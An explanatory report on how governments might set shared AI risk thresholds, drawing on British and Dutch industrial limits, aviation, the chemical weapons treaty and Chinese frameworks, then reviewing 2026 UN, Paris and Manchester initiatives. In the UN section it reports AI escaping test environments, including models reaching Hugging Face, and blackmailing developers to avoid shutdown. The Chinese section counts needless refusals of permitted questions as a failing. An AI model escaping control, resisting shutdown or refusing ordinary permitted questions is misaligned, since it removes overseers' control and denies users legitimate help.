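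The company could withdraw the assistant immediately, and a hospital could stop its own staff from using it. An employee could reveal that the company had ignored a cheap safeguard. Bereaved families could sue for compensation, and the company might change the assistant to avoid more claims, but it could also pay them and leave the assistant unchanged.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might be able to act under its general power over unfair business practices. It used that power to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. A practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Since the assistant saves three people for every one who dies, the FTC would struggle to show that offering it at all is unfair. It would have a much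 stronger case against the company for leaving out a safeguard that would prevent ten deaths a year without affecting the rescues. If the FTC won that case, the company would have to add the safeguard, and the assistant would stay in use.

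## Specifying one threshold for several jurisdictions

The FTC could order a safeguard only for American users. If the assistant's 20 million users live in forty countries, each of the forty governments can decide whether to tolerate the assistant, and they could reasonably disagree even given the same evidence.

The right threshold depends heavily on what people would do without the assistant. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 500 serious medical questions, and a pharmacist does so in 1 of 2,000. People who could easily see a pharmacist are worse off if they ask the assistant instead. But it makes people much safer in a village two days from the nearest clinic, where they would otherwise guess and be dangerously wrong 1 time in 20. Exposure to errors also varies between jurisdictions, since the assistant may work less well in Amharic than in English. A government that can get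 a faulty update withdrawn within a day can also reasonably admit the assistant sooner than one that has no regulator.

One threshold can cover these three differences. The same rule, "no more dangerous than the help people would otherwise get", would reject the assistant in the town and accept it in the village. Differences in values are harder to handle this way, because measurement can't show which country is right. For example, a chatbot that mocks the king may break the law in Thailand but not in Sweden.

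### British and Dutch limits on industrial risk

Britain and the Netherlands both set numerical limits on the danger that chemical plants may pose to people nearby. As written, the Dutch limits are far stricter.

| | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Highest yearly risk of death for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Highest yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 2.5 million |

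*Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a survey of European practice, describes the Dutch decree of 2004. The decree's limit on risk to individuals was binding at homes, schools and hospitals, but only a target at places such as small shops. Existing plants could expose their neighbours to ten times as much risk until 2010. The Dutch figure for group accidents is a guide value that local authorities may exceed if they justify doing so. This value falls with the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill at least 10 people to 1 in 10 million a year for those that kill at least 100.

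In *Tolerable or Acceptable*, Ale (2005) compared the British and Dutch systems and was surprised to find that land use and levels of risk were very similar, although one might expect Dutch neighbours of hazardous sites to be a hundred times safer. He also warned that the same number may not mean the same thing in both countries, because their laws and histories differ.

Companies below the British limit must still meet the ALARP test. HSE also uses much lower figures when it advises councils on new buildings. It advises against most housing where the yearly chance of a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or poison exceeds 10 in a million, and against schools and large estates where it exceeds 1 in a million. Britain therefore also uses a one-in-a-million figure near plants, but for a dose that would probably kill only the most vulnerable people, and a council can ignore the advice. The Dutch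 figure refers to death, and assumes somebody who stands outdoors at the same spot all year.

The method of calculation can differ too. The French and Dutch safety institutes, INERIS and RIVM, each assessed the same fuel depot, and their *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* reports that the two countries calculate risk in significantly different ways. From 2008 the Dutch required everyone to use the same computer program, so that a plant could not pass merely because its consultant had chosen more lenient assumptions.

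Ale's comparison suggests that countries can reach similar safety by different rules, but it is weak evidence that they usually will. Britain and the Netherlands are rich neighbours, and many of the same companies operate in both. The risk levels he compared are also largely calculated, because major accidents are too rare to compare the countries by counting deaths. A conference in Lille after the 2001 explosion in Toulouse, which killed about 30 people, found that differences in methods and data led European countries to different decisions about land use. Governments comparing thresholds therefore need to compare the duties, calculations and enforcement that go with each number.

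### A shared target for aircraft

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe have gone further by setting the same target for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, and accepting largely the same methods for showing that a design meets it. One practical reason is that an airliner may land in three countries in a day and can't be rebuilt to meet different rules in each.

The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country's rules are at least as strict as the international minimum. Countries may set stricter rules for aircraft they register. The United States and the EU have also agreed to accept much of each other's certification work.

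Regulators who share a safety target can still reach different decisions, as they did after the 737 MAX crashes. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did in March 2019. American regulators let it fly again in November 2020. European regulators did their own review, approved its return in January 2021 and temporarily barred pilots from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. They had previously relied heavily on American checks, and although they kept the common target, they now trusted the American findings less.

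Like an airliner, an AI model is usually much the same everywhere a company offers it. The comparison is limited because regulators all agree that a plane crash is a disaster but have no such agreement about much of what a chatbot might do.

### Four ways to align the rules

The most obvious way to set one threshold for several jurisdictions is to use the same text in all of them. The EU's AI Act applies directly in 27 countries, so a company doesn't have to read a separate statute for each. But thresholds can still differ under the same text, since under Article 9 a Finnish provider may accept a risk that a Greek one would not. Jackson and colleagues add that the Act's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" methods of modelling risk, although experts don't agree on what those are.

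Governments can instead agree on a common minimum and leave each country free to be stricter. EU countries did this with the Seveso II Directive on major industrial hazards, which required them to keep dangerous plants at a suitable distance from the public without setting a numerical limit. Flanders set its own numerical limits. Finland planned to require that no accident cause permanent injury outside the plant, and to let operators ignore an accident scenario only if they showed they could always prevent it. France used a grid of likelihood and severity and involved local residents in its decisions.

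Countries can also accept each other's test results while making their own decisions. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed methods. One government may still ban a pesticide that another allows, but neither has to repeat the other's animal tests.

AI institutes have begun to work together on evaluation. Their international network has ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. It completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that Britain and Canada would explore coordinated evaluations.

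A treaty ban goes further than any of these, because governments promise not to engage in the banned activity and to stop everyone on their territory from doing so. Rules can also spread without an agreement when a large market adopts them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California applies its frontier AI law will affect governance around the world. That influence gives California's voters a say over systems used in Nairobi, whose residents can't vote in California.

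### How the chemical weapons treaty defines what is forbidden

Jackson and colleagues cite the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as precedents for treating some risks as intolerable rather than managing them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, is the most useful precedent for AI because chemicals, like AI models, have both peaceful and violent uses.

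Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule lets a waterworks store tonnes of chlorine to purify drinking water while forbidding a militia to put even a kilogram of it in a shell. A list of banned chemicals that included chlorine, which killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915, would close waterworks, and a chemist could evade the list by inventing a new poison.

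The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals mainly to determine how closely inspectors watch them. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. Companies may make phosgene, a First World War gas, in bulk because it is also an ingredient in plastics, but governments must declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes a year. The Novichok nerve agent used to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 was not on any list, but using it was already illegal because the Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Governments listed the Novichoks the following year, which brought them under the rules on declarations and inspections.

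Applied to AI, this approach would forbid building or training a model of any size to design a pathogen for use as a weapon. A vaccine laboratory could use a model with similar abilities, as long as the access it gave suited that research. For example, it could give access to twelve vetted scientists on an isolated network, but it could not offer the model as an open download. A rule based on purpose alone is not enough for general-purpose assistants, because their developers intend no harm, so those systems also need a limit on how much they help someone who does.

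Inspections are the Convention's other great strength. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and an organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to check. Their visits include about 240 industrial sites in an ordinary year. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar test of purpose but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after joining it.

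Inspectors can still miss what a government hides. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. AI would be harder to inspect in some ways, because a finished model fits on a few hard drives, whereas making a nerve agent requires a chemical plant and leaves traces. Training the largest models requires enormous data centres, so inspectors would have a better chance of finding a frontier training run than a copy of the finished model.

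### China's frameworks

Chinese researchers have written thresholds similar to those of American companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with "red lines" for intolerable dangers and "yellow lines" as early warnings. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. In tests that month, the laboratory found no model over a red line. Most models were over the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most were also over the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

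The framework is voluntary. A separate Chinese standard from 2025, based on a technical document from the year before, supports the country's binding rules on generative AI and does set numerical limits. A company tests its chatbot on at least 500 questions it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The limit on needless refusals is worth copying in other countries. But the content that developers must prevent includes incitement to subvert state power, alongside discrimination and violence. Another government could adopt the same percentages but use entirely different questions.

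Chinese and Western experts already agree in part on catastrophic dangers, as the red lines scientists drew at a 2024 meeting in Beijing suggest, but their governments disagree about speech. Relations between the governments complicate even the areas of agreement. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) takes its title from that summer's meetings, but by September the two countries had held talks on AI. OpenAI then proposed international standards and new ways to track misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

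### From Geneva to Manchester

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Beforehand, Global Partners, the human rights organisation behind *Drawing the Line* (2026), urged governments to make enforceable red lines the "minimum common denominator".

In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on red lines. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, quotes him as saying that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid shutdown, "is AI that is too powerful". People in any country can tell whether an escape has happened, as it had that summer when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face. But a developer that runs fewer demanding tests will see fewer escapes, so a usable threshold would have to specify the tests to avoid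 rewarding companies for testing less.

The same month, Australia joined a call by 22 countries for mandatory checks before release, independent evaluation and the sharing of data on serious incidents. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ*, an article for a Russian technology site, that the call set no uniform rules or penalties.

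Nine governments and nine companies signed the more detailed *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) on November 9. They promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers agreed to keep the means to shut down models within their control, including during training. The signatories committed to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each country decides what level of risk is acceptable. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the governments of the United States and China did not.

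Britain wants a wider agreement when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, none of which specifies a threshold. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check them, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, had not yet published details of proposed international standards, which were due before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

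The AI Security Institute's October plans, set out in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), describe technical practices that could later inform formal standards, but the Institute says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. It could hardly do so, since it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The government intends to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is risky, because Britain will be asking other countries for independent checks that it cannot compel at home. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan also needs support from the United States and China.

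### A specification with seven fields

Most of these texts name a danger but leave out something a tester or regulator would need. A complete threshold has seven fields: the outcome to prevent, the population to protect, the level or test, the evidence that counts, the safety margin, the consequence of crossing the threshold, and the authority that decides. The examples below use invented numbers to show how governments might fill in these fields for two harms.

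| Field | Help with biological weapons | Sexual images made without consent | Common or local? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Someone makes a biological weapon with a model's help | A realistic sexual image of an identifiable person who did not explicitly agree | Common, though countries may widen the definition of a sexual image |
| Population | Everyone in the world | Anyone pictured, including people who never use the system | Common |
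| Level or test | Novices with the model must not succeed twice as often as novices with only the internet | No tools built for the purpose; general tools must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | Common minimum |
| Evidence | An independent trial with at least 200 people in each group | At least 3,000 attempts in each language, with no failures | Common, with testers who know the local language |
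| Margin | The whole 95% range must be below double, or below 1.5 times for downloadable models | 6,000 clean attempts instead of 3,000, because users invent new tricks | Common minimum |
| Consequence | No release anywhere until the model passes | Image editing stays off until it passes; fines | Common for weapons, mostly local for images |
| Authority | National regulators, which must warn each other | National regulators and courts | Local |

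The evidence field can matter as much as the level. Suppose 20% of novices with only the internet complete a harmless version of the difficult laboratory steps, compared with 26% of those with the model, so the model makes success 1.3 times as likely. With 200 people in each group, the 95% range is about 0.9 to 1.9, and the model passes. With 50 in each group, the same percentages give a range of about 0.6 to 2.7, and it fails. Two countries with identical limits would reach opposite verdicts because one ran a larger trial. The model that passed would still fail if it were released for download, because 1.9 is above the 1.5 limit for downloadable models. Testers would also have to remove a downloadable model's safeguards before the trial, because anyone who downloads it can remove them.

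For images, the rule of three requires 3,000 attempts in each language. If a filter fails once in 10,000 attempts in English but once in 50 in Indonesian, and 1% of attempts are in Indonesian, the overall rate is about 1 in 3,300. The company would pass easily on the average rate while providing much weaker protection in Indonesian.

Local law may prevent the test. In many countries, a tester who produced a sexual image of a child while checking a filter would commit a crime. In November 2025, the British government proposed an exemption for authorised testers. A country without such an exemption could accept British results, much as OECD members accept each other's chemical safety data.

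The biological threshold needs more common fields than the intimate-image threshold because a pathogen made abroad can reach people whose own governments rejected the model. Images cross borders too, but a regulator can still protect many residents by making a company block requests from within the country. Countries also disagree about where the harm begins. An edited picture of a woman without her headscarf could ruin her life in one country and pass unnoticed in another, so some governments might count it as an intimate image. The EU's new ban on systems that generate such images depends on consent. A country that prohibits all pornography might not accept consent as a defence, but it could still adopt the same common minimum as the EU.

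### Whether a common threshold sinks to the weakest

Governments that need unanimous agreement tend to settle for what the most reluctant one accepts. For example, the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced any rules after 13 years.

A threshold shared by several jurisdictions can start weak and be tightened later. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of certain chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996. Better evidence of the damage and cheaper substitutes made this possible. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. The precedent is only partly reassuring for AI, because a banned capability has no obvious substitute.

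A common minimum does little harm if stricter countries can keep their own rules, but it becomes a maximum when a higher authority overrides those rules. The AI Act, for example, generally stops EU members from adding restrictions on the systems it covers. Opponents of a weak common threshold should therefore first check whether it overrides local law.

Mutual recognition also means that one regulator's mistake can let a dangerous model into every market. *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (Cohen, 2012) describes how reporters invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws and found a certifier in Slovakia prepared to approve it for sale across the EU. Suppose ten regulators each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, a company that applies to all ten has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of getting it through.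 Countries can avoid most of this risk by sharing test results while making their own decisions, and by requiring companies to disclose every failed application.

### Whether it imposes one culture's ethics

Global Partners answer this objection by arguing that red lines only apply human rights law that governments have already accepted. That is a good reply to a government that has promised to respect privacy and then builds a system to track everyone by their face, but it works less well in disputes about what the promise requires. For example, Global Partners report broad agreement on banning predictive policing, yet police forces in several democracies have used it and presumably believe it is compatible with their obligations.

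People can also support the same prohibition for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus" in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A Catholic, a Confucian and a utilitarian would give different reasons why nobody may help start a plague, but they can agree on the rule. They might not agree on a rule about insulting religion. A global text should contain the first kind of rule and leave the second to national law, even though some people will then live under rules that outsiders consider unjust.

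The objection applies more to the choice of dangers than to the wording of any one limit. The countries that host AI companies have had the most influence over that choice, and they have concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Kenya is the only African member of the network of AI institutes, and Sierra Leone's was the only African government to sign in Paris. Officials in either country might rank a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in local languages higher. The seven fields would work for that harm too, but somebody has to propose it, and governments without their own testers will need help collecting the evidence.
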